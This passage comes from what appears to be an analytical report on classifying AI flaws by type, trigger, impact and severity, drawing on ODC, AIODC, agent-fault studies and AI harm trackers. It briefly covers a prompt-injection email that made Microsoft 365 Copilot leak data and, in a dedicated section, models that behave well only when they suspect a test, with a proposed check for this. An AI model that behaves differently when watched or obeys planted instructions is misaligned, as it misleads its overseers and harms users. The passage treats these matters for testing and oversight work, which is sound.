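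OpenAI's explanation is persuasive, but it does not show how much each correction contributed. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality, but rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had it. Retiring the personality therefore suppressed the behaviour in GPT-5.4 without removing its cause. OpenAI reports no experiment in which it removed only the reward.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) provides a more controlled example. It studies models that change their answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. In Llama-3, retraining three layers fixed 11.3% of these failures. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs and requires no training, fixed 12.2%. Because two very different corrections had almost the same success rate, knowing that one of them worked would tell us little about the fault. Most failures were fixed by neither, so a scheme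 that assigns a type only after a successful correction would leave them unclassified.

### What could replace the correction

The easiest alternative for outsiders is to classify the behaviour that departed from the specification, which they can describe without access to the developer's systems. The description also stays the same however the developer responds. But the specification may not cover the behaviour. No rule forbade goblins, for example, and OpenAI remarks that a single one could be charming; the flaw was how often they appeared. More importantly, different faults can produce the same behaviour. An assistant might invent a refund rule because the software dropped the policy, because nobody supplied a policy, or because the model did not follow the one it was given. These faults need different repairs, but all three would be classed as "invented rule".

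Classifying flaws by the mechanism that investigators find avoids this problem. If a developer learns that a reward favoured creature words, they can change that reward and look for the same fault elsewhere. However, OpenAI needed its training records and several months to find this, and few reports will receive so much attention. Investigators can also stop at different depths, with one describing a faulty reward and another the layers of the model where the resulting habit is located.

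*Fragile Reasoning* tries to classify failures at the deeper level, by whether they are localized in a few layers or are distributed or entangled across the model. It predicts that localized failures will be easiest to repair. Steering recovered more failures in Llama-3, the example of localized failure, than in Qwen (7.2%) or Mistral (5.2%). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the models differ in many ways besides the class of their failures. Recipients of ordinary flaw reports can't be expected to do this analysis.

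The component at fault is a more practical basis for a type. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source projects for building AI agents, systems in which a model plans steps and uses tools. It grouped 34 fault types by component and recorded symptoms and root causes in separate fields, with 12 classes each. In one case, the type was a configuration error, the symptom was an error in the program's exchange with the model, and the root cause was an ambiguous configuration. Separate fields let readers look up all configuration errors, whatever their symptoms.

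The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned infrastructure such as incompatible software packages. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control. The published counts for the four groups add up to 370, which leaves 15 faults unaccounted for. These proportions reflect the sources Shah and colleagues used. They drew on resolved problem reports and accepted code changes, so most of the faults were ones a programmer could repair. A model's tendency to invent facts is rarely fixed by a code change. When the researchers surveyed 145 practitioners, 83.8% said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, but some asked for classes for semantic failures, where an output has the right form but the wrong meaning.

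A record should also distinguish the component at fault from the component that somebody changed to correct the behaviour. In Codex, OpenAI changed the instructions, but the instructions had not taught the model to mention goblins. It is probably best to use the type only for the faulty component and what was wrong with it, allow "unknown", and record the behaviour and the correction separately. A report would then be useful from the start, and an investigator could fill in the type later. However, many reports may stay at "unknown", especially when the faulty component is the model itself.

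### Faults at the boundaries between components

A system can fail because its components don't match, even when each one works as its maker intended. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studied 150 production incidents in systems that combine several AI components. In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The part that processed users' questions still used the old model. The search therefore returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

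Paul and Nandy took 97 incidents from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They grouped them into 23 failure modes according to the boundary where each failure began, and the modes into five categories:

| Category | Incidents | Share | Example of a mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Out-of-date search index |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented content when the supplied documents are poor |
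| Tool | 29 | 19.3% | One slow tool holds up the rest of the system |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Components that encode text differently |

Locating a fault at a boundary between components helps because monitors often check each component separately. In 51% of the incidents, the system passed all its health checks while giving wrong output. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

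The categories can also help identify a remedy. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults into a test system, strict rules about the form of data passing between components reduced integration failures by 92%. They based these faults on their own taxonomy and tested only one system of six components, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

The modes mix different kinds of category. "Context poisoning via injection" is an attack, and "agent starvation under load" combines a symptom with a trigger. The rule about where a failure began also seems hard to apply. Paul and Nandy observe that generation failures often result from poor retrieval, but under their rule those should count as retrieval failures. The true share of retrieval failures may therefore exceed 25.3%.

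To be included, an incident had to have a documented root cause analysis and involve at least two interacting components. These criteria made it possible to assign a boundary, but they excluded failures that nobody could explain, many of which are probably flaws in a model's own behaviour.

### AIODC and the 42 Keras defects

*A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)* (Alannsary, 2025) adapts ODC directly to AI. The abstract lists Data, Learning and Thinking as three new attributes, but in the framework itself they are classes of a single new field called "AI". Data covers problems with training or test data, Learning covers faults in the training process, and Thinking covers faults in inference, logic or decisions. A fourth class, Not Related, is for ordinary software defects. AIODC also adds a "Catastrophic" severity level and replaces IBM's list of impacts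 with quality characteristics for AI.

To test the framework, two people classified 42 defects involving Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. They had two hours of training beforehand, and a third person settled their disagreements.

| Class | Defects | Share | What they included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 18 | 42.9% | Wrong loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), unsuitable batch size |
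| Thinking | 14 | 33.3% | Wrong network architecture, wrong type of layer |
| Not Related | 8 | 19.0% | Outdated or incorrect calls to the library |
| Data | 2 | 4.8% | Data of the wrong shape, missing preparation step |

Alannsary concludes that Learning defects are the most common and mainly reduce efficiency, whereas Thinking defects mainly reduce trustworthiness and accuracy. The division is less clear in the paper's table of impacts, which labels 10 of the 14 Thinking defects and 10 of the 18 Learning defects as affecting trustworthiness. The paper also links Learning defects to high severity. Part of that link comes from its rules for rating severity, which give a wrong loss function, always a Learning defect, as an example of the worst level.

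The name "Thinking" is also misleading, because all 14 defects in the class are choices about the network's structure that a programmer made before training, not reasoning mistakes by a finished model. In ODC's terms, each is an error that a programmer wrote into a program and could correct there.

The defects are in programs that use libraries such as Keras, not in the libraries themselves. They come from a collection described in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022), which excludes bugs in the libraries and in the data. The small Data class is therefore mostly a result of how Morovati and colleagues built the collection, and does not show that data causes only 5% of AI defects. They also kept only bugs they could reproduce, about 5.3% of those they reviewed on GitHub.

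The study therefore shows that people can apply AIODC to errors in model-building code, but it provides very little evidence about flaws in a deployed language model. A company can choose a sensible loss function, train a model without programming errors and still release one that flatters its users. AIODC would at least separate a problem in the training data from one in training, if the developer knew which it was. In the goblin case even that distinction would be difficult, because a reward created the habit and the model's own outputs then carried it into later training data. Learning and Data would both be reasonable answers, but a field should allow only one.

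### The refund report under three schemes

The table shows how much the classification of the refund example depends on the scheme. It gives the most plausible class under ODC, AIODC and Tian and colleagues' taxonomy of prompt defects, first for someone who can inspect the shop's software and then for someone who has only the customer's screenshot.

| Scheme | With access to the software | With only the screenshot |
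|---|---|---|
| ODC | Algorithm | No basis for a choice |
| AIODC | Not Related | Thinking |
| Prompt defects | Context overflow, or forgotten instructions | Missing relevant context |

The ODC type is algorithm, because a programmer with access to the software corrects the procedure that selects which text to drop. AIODC treats that procedure as ordinary software, so it classifies the defect as unrelated to AI. Shah and colleagues put mistakes in handling a model's text limit under the agent's reasoning and control. Tian and colleagues' taxonomy describes this kind of fault most closely, but the refund case fits two of its classes. One is context overflow, in which a conversation exceeds the model's limit, and the other is forgotten instructions, in which earlier instructions are no longer in the text the model receives.

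These differences affect who handles the report. The ODC type sends the report to the programmer who can repair the fault. "Not Related" might remove it from a review of AI flaws, even though the fault matters only because a language model invents a rule to fill the gap. "Missing relevant context" might send it to whoever writes the prompts instead of someone who can repair the software.

The disagreement grows when several companies have the same fault. Suppose that the shop rewrites its procedure, the airline blocks answers about baggage allowances and the phone company adds an instruction about cancellation fees. If each company records its correction as the type, the three reports will have different types. The reports will match if each company instead investigates and records that its software discards the instructions first, even though two of the companies have not yet repaired the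 fault.

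## Trigger: what made the flaw appear

The trigger is the condition that lets an existing flaw appear. In the refund example, it is a conversation that exceeds the model's limit. Even if all three companies record that their software discards the instructions first, their testers still need to know when the flaw causes trouble.

People can easily confuse the trigger with the user's intention or with the root cause, which in this case is the shop's failure to test long conversations. A long conversation is the same trigger whether or not the customer meant to push out the policy. The trigger is also broader than the exact input. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) define triggers as broad conditions or activities, not the specific circumstances that set off each fault. Testers who try many long conversations may find failures beyond the one they can confirm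 by repeating the customer's question about returns.

Inputs that cause failures also tend to lie close together. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* presents evidence that a fault can affect a contiguous region of a program's possible inputs. If each input resembles the last, the program can run for a long time before it enters such a region, even a large one. Tests that use only short conversations could miss a large region for much the same reason.

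People can record a trigger before anyone knows the cause, because it describes the circumstances of the failure and not the repair. IBM's customer reports described those circumstances so that engineers could recreate the failure, and Chillarege and Bassin could later identify the triggers from the reports. *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, a case study of ODC, notes that triggers tend to be easier to extract from old test logs than some other fields. An AI developer's logs could likewise include the length of a conversation, the tools the model used and the model's version. Yet classifications of AI faults often omit the trigger. Shah and colleagues, for example, did not record it for their agent faults, so a tester can't learn directly from their data what conditions to try.

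### What triggers revealed at IBM

Chillarege and colleagues give an example from MVS, IBM's operating system for mainframe computers. Among customer-reported defects that corrupted main storage, the computer's working memory, the most common trigger was a boundary condition, such as a list that is empty or exactly full. Timing, as when two operations happen in an unlucky order, triggered only 12.4% of these defects, although engineers commonly believed it was the main trigger.

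This changed how IBM should look for these defects. For boundary conditions, reading the code and checking what happens at each limit is better than testing the system on a variety of hardware, which had been the obvious plan. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that inspecting the code would find many more of these defects for the same cost or less, though they report no trial that compared the two methods.

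Triggers also differed between two IBM databases over about three years of customer use. In DB2, the younger product, most triggers involved heavy workloads or other stress, while IMS had a much more even mix. Chillarege and colleagues suggest that DB2 was still being deployed in new environments, whereas IMS's customers had settled into stable workloads. DB2's testers could therefore concentrate on stress tests, but no single kind of test would have helped IMS as much.

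The absence of a trigger can be informative. In one design review, checking compatibility with other products revealed no interface defects, even though the product had to interact heavily with them. Either the design was excellent or the review was poor. The team turned out to lack people with cross-product experience, so IBM held a second review.

Chillarege and Bassin matched each trigger to the kind of check that should have exercised it. They classified 2,770 faults that customers had found in an operating system in the two years after release. Only 26% of the faults had triggers, such as heavy load or recovery from an error, that belonged to system test, the last stage. The rest had triggers that belonged to earlier reviews or function tests, though many engineers had hoped that faults escaped only from system test.

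### Comparing tests with real use

The main use of triggers is to find holes in testing. In a hypothetical example, an AI developer finds 400 flaws before release, mostly by asking single questions. In the six months after release, customers report another 200, not counting duplicates.

| Trigger | Found in testing | Found by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 260 (65%) | 44 (22%) |
| Unusual input | 80 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
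| Text from a third party | 28 (7%) | 22 (11%) |
| Long conversation | 20 (5%) | 68 (34%) |
| Tool failure | 12 (3%) | 56 (28%) |

Long conversations and tool failures triggered 8% of the flaws found in testing but 62% of those that customers found. The developer should probably test both more.

To decide how to improve its testing, the developer also needs to know how many tests of each kind it ran. Suppose only 200 of its 20,000 tests were long conversations, and they revealed 20 flaws. That is one flaw for every 10 tests, compared with about one for every 50 in the other tests, so long conversations were a productive kind of test that the developer hardly used. If it had instead run 5,000 long conversations and found only 20 flaws, the test conversations probably didn't resemble those of its customers, and running more of the same would help little.

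A trigger that is more common in testing than afterwards is less worrying. Unusual inputs account for 20% of flaws in testing and 5% afterwards, perhaps because the developer found and repaired most of these flaws. Chillarege and colleagues' ideal of similar distributions is too simple. If testers removed every flaw with a certain trigger, that trigger would disappear from customers' reports, and the distributions would differ because the tests had worked. Customers may also fail to notice some flaws, since a plausible wrong answer to an ordinary question is less obvious than a crash.

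The comparison also depends on when the developer makes it. In the operating system Chillarege and Bassin studied, failures during startup or restart appeared almost immediately, but failures under heavy load appeared only in the second year. An AI developer that looked only at the first month's reports might miss triggers that appear once customers connect the model to more tools.

*The Agent Incident Registry* compares the triggers of real incidents with those covered by a test set. It collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents, after merging 115 duplicates. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker. The paper also finds that all 1,054 agent tests in InjecAgent involve an attacker who plants instructions in text that a tool returns. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database during routine work. This gap exists because InjecAgent was designed to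 test only planted instructions, and a developer would normally use other tests too. The paper warns that its counts cannot determine which tests deserve priority, because the records depend on who publishes them.

Developers can also close the gap by building tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that ordinary test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses that could make a new model misbehave. It describes a method in which a developer replays earlier conversations with the new model and examines its responses. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data for improving models. The triggers in such tests resemble those in past use, whether or not anyone has classified them, but old conversations cannot include a tool the developer has just added.

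### Candidate triggers for AI

Chillarege and Bassin warn that it takes several years of data and trials to establish a good set of triggers. No such set exists for AI, but these eight classes are a plausible start:

| Candidate class | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request | The failure needs no special condition |
| Unusual input | The request is rare or badly formed, such as a blurred scan |
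| Long context | The failure goes away when the conversation or document is shorter |
| Retrieved or third-party content | The failure depends on text from elsewhere, such as a web page or email |
| Tool or environment failure | A tool or the surrounding system is slow, unavailable or broken |
| Adversarial input | Somebody designed the input to defeat a safeguard |
| Change of model version | A product fails because the model it relies on has changed |
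| Interaction with other agents | The failure depends on what another AI agent sends or does |

"Ordinary request" corresponds to ODC's "normal mode". If many flaws found in late testing have this trigger, earlier checks were probably weak. When nobody has looked for a special condition, the right answer is "unknown" rather than "ordinary request".

The most serious overlap is between adversarial input, which is defined by what somebody intended, and third-party content, which is defined by where the text came from. In June 2025, researchers showed that an email belonging to both classes could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Third-party content can also cause failures without an attacker. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a study of 900 agent runs, found that irrelevant data in the material a model was reading could lead it to reason incorrectly.

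A better scheme would replace "adversarial input" with a separate yes-or-no field for whether somebody caused the failure deliberately. The Copilot email would then be classified as third-party content with an attacker, and a strange prompt that a user designed to defeat a safeguard would be unusual input with an attacker. The Agent Incident Registry already records the absence of an attacker separately from the pathway that began an event. However, one of its eight pathway families is "no-adversary autonomous action", from which a tester can learn that nobody attacked the agent but not what conditions to recreate.

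A message from another agent is also third-party content in a sense, but a separate class for other agents is useful if analysts reserve it for failures that depend on agents working together, such as two agents that each assume the other has checked the result. If an agent merely passes on a misleading web page, "third-party content" is the better choice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an earlier study, MAST, that examined more than 1,600 runs and made "inter-agent misalignment" one of its three categories of failure.

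When a tool returns wrong information, the trigger could be classed as a tool failure or as third-party content. A simple test is whether the tool worked as its maker intended. A search engine that finds a false article has worked, so the trigger is the article, but one that returns nothing because it has reached a usage limit has failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes such limits among its "contextual factors". Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, found many timeouts among 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's systems for running models.

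A change of model version is a trigger only if it exposes an existing flaw. Suppose a shop's software requires prices in a particular format, and a new model writes them differently. The change of model is a trigger because the weakness was already in the shop's software. By contrast, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes how an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering. That update seems to have introduced the flaw or made it much worse, so it belongs in a field for when the flaw entered the system, like ODC's "age".

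The goblin case shows that the list needs another class, for settings. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced most of the goblins, but a user might have asked it an ordinary question. Classifying the trigger as "ordinary request" would hide the setting that mattered most. IBM had similar classes for unusual hardware and software configurations. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) also supports adding this class. It examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and attributed the main reliability problems to the environment, configuration and deployment, not to the models. Those users mostly have to set up models on their own, so settings probably matter less for people who use a company's website.

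"Long context" is also too broad as a trigger. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, 15 models averaged 90% with the whole instruction at once but 65% when it arrived gradually. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations, which are almost certainly too short to exceed a model's context limit. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with 17 models on medical questions. When the models saw the possible answers in sequence instead of together, their accuracy and their ability to resist wrong suggestions fell by up to 30% on average.

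Information that arrives gradually should therefore be a separate class. It needs different tests, because a tester can create it in two short messages, whereas the refund failure needs a lot of text. Dangerous behaviour also often starts early. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 unsafe test runs by AI agents and found that the first unsafe step came within the model's first two turns in 93 of them (54.7%).

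### Triggers that only change the odds

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same conversation can fail once and succeed the next time. Software engineers face a milder version of this problem. They call a fault a "Bohrbug" if it reliably causes a failure under the same conditions, and a "Mandelbug" if its conditions are so complex that it seems random. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) cites a study in which 61.4% of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions were Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. An engineer who knew enough about a Mandelbug's conditions could in principle reproduce it, but a language model's failure may not recur even when the report includes the entire conversation.

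For such systems, a condition is a trigger if it makes the failure clearly more likely. Suppose an assistant invents a refund rule in 2% of short conversations and 20% of long ones. Length is then a trigger, even though most long conversations go well and a few short ones go badly. To show this, a tester has to run both kinds many times. In 100 runs of each, the tester would expect about 2 failures in the short conversations and 20 in the long ones. With only five runs of each, all the long conversations would have a 33% chance of succeeding, and the tester might conclude that length didn't matter.

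If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer who runs a reported prompt 20 times has only a 33% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 2% of the time, and needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance. OpenAI calculates that it takes 100,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%. Developers should therefore not close a report just because they cannot reproduce the failure in a few attempts.

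Some triggers mainly make a model less predictable. Laban and Hayashi measured aptitude by a model's performance in its best runs, and unreliability by the gap between its best and worst runs. According to *SeDT* (2026), which builds on their work, giving instructions gradually reduced aptitude by 16% but increased unreliability by 112%. A developer who repeated such a conversation once could therefore easily get a good answer. A report should ideally give the failure rate with and without the suspected trigger, though few members of the public can measure either.

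### Several triggers at once

The refund failure appears only when the conversation is long and includes a question about a rule that the software has dropped. Ranganathan and colleagues faced a similar problem with incidents that had several contributing causes, and chose the cause that the incident summary mentioned first. This method is quick, but the result depends on the order in which the summary's writer mentioned the causes.

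A better method is to remove one condition at a time and repeat the conversation. If the failure becomes much rarer whichever condition is removed, both are triggers. The analyst can record both but should mark the one that is less common in ordinary use as the main trigger. Questions about refunds are routine for a shop, so the main trigger here is the length of the conversation. If nobody can repeat the conversation, the analyst has to judge which condition to choose.

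Recording only the main trigger of each flaw can hide a gap in testing. A developer might test long conversations and tool failures thoroughly but never test a tool that fails late in a long conversation, and the distribution of single triggers would not reveal this. Nine trigger classes form 36 pairs, too many to test equally, but the developer could use customers' reports to choose which to test first.

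### Models that recognise a test

Comparing testing with real use assumes that a system behaves the same way in both under the same conditions. This is usually true of ordinary software, but an AI model may behave differently in a test because it can detect signs of one, such as an artificial scenario. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of evaluations of whether models behave as intended.

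Suppose a model always follows a rule when it suspects it is being tested, but sometimes breaks the rule otherwise. The trigger is then the model's belief that the situation is real. Testers could try every class in the table and find no failures, while customers report them on ordinary requests. More tests of the same kind would not help.

To check whether suspecting a test suppresses a failure, a developer could replay the failed conversation many times, first unchanged and then with obvious signs of a test. A lower failure rate in the second version would suggest that it does. The signs might also affect the model in some other way, such as by making the request harder to understand, so the developer should try several kinds. A user who reports the original failure cannot run this experiment and will probably describe an ordinary request. The developer should add "model did not suspect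 a test" as a trigger only after running it, and keep the user's answer alongside.

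## Impact: what harm followed and how severe it was

Impact is the kind of harm a flaw caused or could have caused, such as financial loss or loss of privacy. Severity is how bad that harm is, rated on an ordered scale. If the shop refuses to refund the kettle, the impact is financial loss and the severity is low.

People often use one severity label for three different things: the harm that happened, the harm that could have happened, and how soon somebody should repair the flaw. NASA gives an example of a label for urgency from one of its organisations, where a "critical" change request is essential to the project and staff should estimate its cost within a week. A misspelt company name on a home page harms nobody but needs correcting today, while a dangerous flaw in a product that nobody uses any more can wait.

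### Severity labels in software

ODC treats a defect's type and trigger as causes, and its impact and severity as effects. According to Alannsary, the original scheme rates severity as critical, high, medium or low. It sorts impact using an IBM list called CUPRIMD (capability, usability, performance, reliability, installability, maintainability and documentation). These are all things a customer wants from a product. Under this list, the false claim of drug use in a patient's record would probably count as a reliability problem for the clinic that bought the software, and the effect on the patient, who is not the customer, would not be recorded.

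People also disagree about severity when they report the same defect. In *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) studied reports that experts on three open-source projects had marked as duplicates. The study left out reports labelled "normal", because some reporters choose that label by default.

| Project | Duplicate reports studied | Share in groups with conflicting labels | Agreement (alpha) |
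|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 422 | 28.9% | 0.538 |
| Mozilla | 1,471 | 36.6% | 0.675 |
| Eclipse | 4,965 | 50.8% | 0.595 |

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. By a common rule, data with an alpha below 0.667 are unreliable, so only Mozilla's data pass, and barely. The researchers read 1,394 reports marked as duplicates, in 437 groups with conflicting labels, and found that in 95% of the groups the reports described the same problem.

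The paper's headline figure of 51% applies only to Eclipse. It also counts every report in a group if even one label differs, and leaving out the label "normal" removed more than three-quarters of the duplicates. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a crash that makes one user lose a day's work may only annoy another. But this can't explain why the same person sometimes reported a bug twice with different labels. Still, of 21 developers who answered a survey, 16 considered severity always or most of the time when resolving a bug.

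### The CSET AI Harm Framework

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, start from whoever was harmed, customer or not. They developed their framework at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drawing on about 100 incidents that CSET had annotated. To record an AI harm, an analyst has to find four elements:

1. **An entity**, which can be a person, a group, a company, a place or a thing.
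2. **Harm** to that entity, or a reasonable probability of harm.
3. **A direct link** between the harm and the AI's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm would not have occurred if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently.
4. **An AI system**, which each organisation has to define for itself.

Requiring a direct link excludes some accidents that involve AI. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check, so this was not an AI harm. A year later, an Uber that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. This did count as an AI harm, since the model had trouble recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians. An AI harm can also occur without a malfunction. If licence-plate readers count as AI, the police officers who used them to track their partners caused an AI harm, even though an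 analyst might find no fault to record as the flaw type.

The analyst then decides whether the harm is tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material, so other people can verify it. It includes injury, financial loss and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes harmful content, unequal treatment and violations of privacy, rights or democratic norms. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it is debatable whether this harmed the referee or the fans.

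Finally, the analyst separates a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which it could reasonably occur. A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent. When CSET adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, it made this distinction only for tangible harm, because news reports often lacked the detail needed to make it for intangible harm. So a biased hiring tool that a company withdrew before use would fall in the same class as one that had rejected thousands of applicants.

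### Rating severity with a language model

Hoffmann and Frase left severity for later work. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now has a severity scale based on CSET's harm categories. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads an incident's reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each of 13 categories of harm at one of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories come from CSET, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

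A language model makes it practical to re-rate every incident when the scale changes, a task that would take people a long time. In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced its 0-to-10 scale with a 1-to-5 scale and reclassified the whole dataset.

The tracker's developers state several limits. The scale rates individual incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. One incident can count in several categories. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a low rating may mean only that a journalist didn't mention the harm.

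This last limit affects research that uses the ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, each with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. It measured how concentrated the ratings were in each harm category and suggests that highly concentrated categories may deserve a closer look. Environmental harm was among the most concentrated, but the tracker's *Harm Severity* page lists only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Ratings are also concentrated when nearly all of them are "negligible", so the result may reflect how little environmental harm the reports mention.

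The developers say that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a low standard, because in a ten-incident pilot described in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts' severity ratings had an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The names of the levels can also mislead. Alannsary put "catastrophic" above "critical" in AIODC because AI may be used in areas such as medical diagnosis. NASA already lists this level for software defect records. The rating depends on how critical the application is, whether the harm is reversible and how far the failure spreads. Alannsary rated 9 of the 42 Keras defects catastrophic and none low, despite considering Keras only moderately critical. A wrong loss function counts as catastrophic if it permanently ruins a model's training,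 but a programmer can usually correct it and train again. The share of catastrophic defects in AIODC is therefore not comparable to the share of catastrophic incidents in the MIT tracker.

### Whether impact should be the main field

A form with separate fields for type, trigger, impact and root cause still has to ask about one of them first, and staff still have to choose which reports to open first. Impact is a good basis for both choices. Reporters can often describe it without access to the system, and it determines whom to warn. The developer should warn residents if an assistant leaks their addresses, and hospitals if it recommends a wrong dose. Legal duties often depend on harm too. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows ten days to report a death but only two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company with a hundred open reports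 should also repair a flaw that injures people before one that only produces odd output.

However, impact is a poor guide to what needs repair. Reports of the same flaw fall into different harm categories, as the shop's refund and address reports did, partly because harm depends on where people use a system. For example, a transcription program that invents a sentence might embarrass a podcaster, endanger a patient or mislead a court.

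Unrelated flaws can also fall into the same impact category. Hoffmann and Frase's examples of tangible harm include market crashes that involved trading algorithms and a deepfake scam that cost a British firm several hundred thousand dollars. Both caused financial losses, but a remedy for one would not prevent the other.

Impact should therefore decide which reports people handle first and whom they warn. Analysts should group reports by type and trigger to prevent further flaws. CSET's own work has moved in this direction. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) shifts the focus from the kinds of harm to how AI causes them.

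### Why a near miss needs two severity ratings

The harm a flaw causes also depends on luck. Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The table lists the three outcomes they give and adds ratings on the World Health Organization's scale for harm to patients, which runs from none through mild, moderate and severe to death.

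| Outcome | CSET class | Actual severity | Credible worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian, who needs major surgery | Harm event | Severe | Death |
| The pedestrian jumps out of the way | Near miss | None | Death |
| The junction is empty | Harm issue, but not a near miss | None | Death |

The car has the same flaw each time. If the developer rated only actual severity, it might ignore the flaw until somebody was hurt, but if it rated only the worst case, its records would not show whether anyone had been hurt.

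CSET's first taxonomy rated actual harm and near misses on the same severity scale. Its "severe" rating covered incidents in which a few people were gravely injured or killed and incidents in which they almost were, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. A separate field recorded whether harm had occurred, but it was marked "unclear" for 44 of 100 incidents. For those 44, readers can't tell from the two fields whether the severity rating describes actual harm.

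Ratings of actual and potential harm can differ, as they did for a near miss at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database there in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 out of 5, but the potential harm at 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the weakness.

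The worst case has to be credible, because almost any flaw could lead to disaster if you imagine enough further failures. A workable rule is to vary the circumstances, such as who is at the junction, without adding a second, unrelated fault. The rater should also explain in a sentence how the harm would happen, since reporters may exaggerate the worst case and developers may play it down.

People can make such ratings before anyone is hurt. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the same WHO scale to rate the potential harm of wrong next steps in a patient's care. The rating does not show how likely the harm is.

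### Small, delayed and multiple harms

Rating incidents one at a time can hide small harms to many people. Users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. But they also found that the case did not meet the scale's numerical definition of level 4 in any single category, so the higher rating rests more on their judgment than on the scale. The numerical definitions do not cover distress or loss of dignity well.

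It would be better to record the severity of the harm to a typical affected person separately from the number of people affected. Suppose an AI system invents a refund rule that costs 10,000 customers £40 each. Rating the harm "severe" would suggest that individuals suffered a large loss, such as losing a home, while rating it only "minor" would hide the £400,000 total.

The number of people affected is often very uncertain. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025. Because some entries described large groups of users, they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

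Some harms continue without any single event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since some would have had the same problems without it. Gomez and colleagues propose tracking such rates and acting when they rise abnormally, as financial firms do with fraud losses.

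Other harms appear late. A false note about drug use might cause no harm until a doctor reads it years later and withholds a painkiller. Each severity rating should therefore have a date and be revised when more is known. Software teams seldom revise theirs. Tian and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of bug reports kept their original severity label. The developer may also never see the later harm. For example, it might notice that someone has stolen a model but never learn what the thief does with it.

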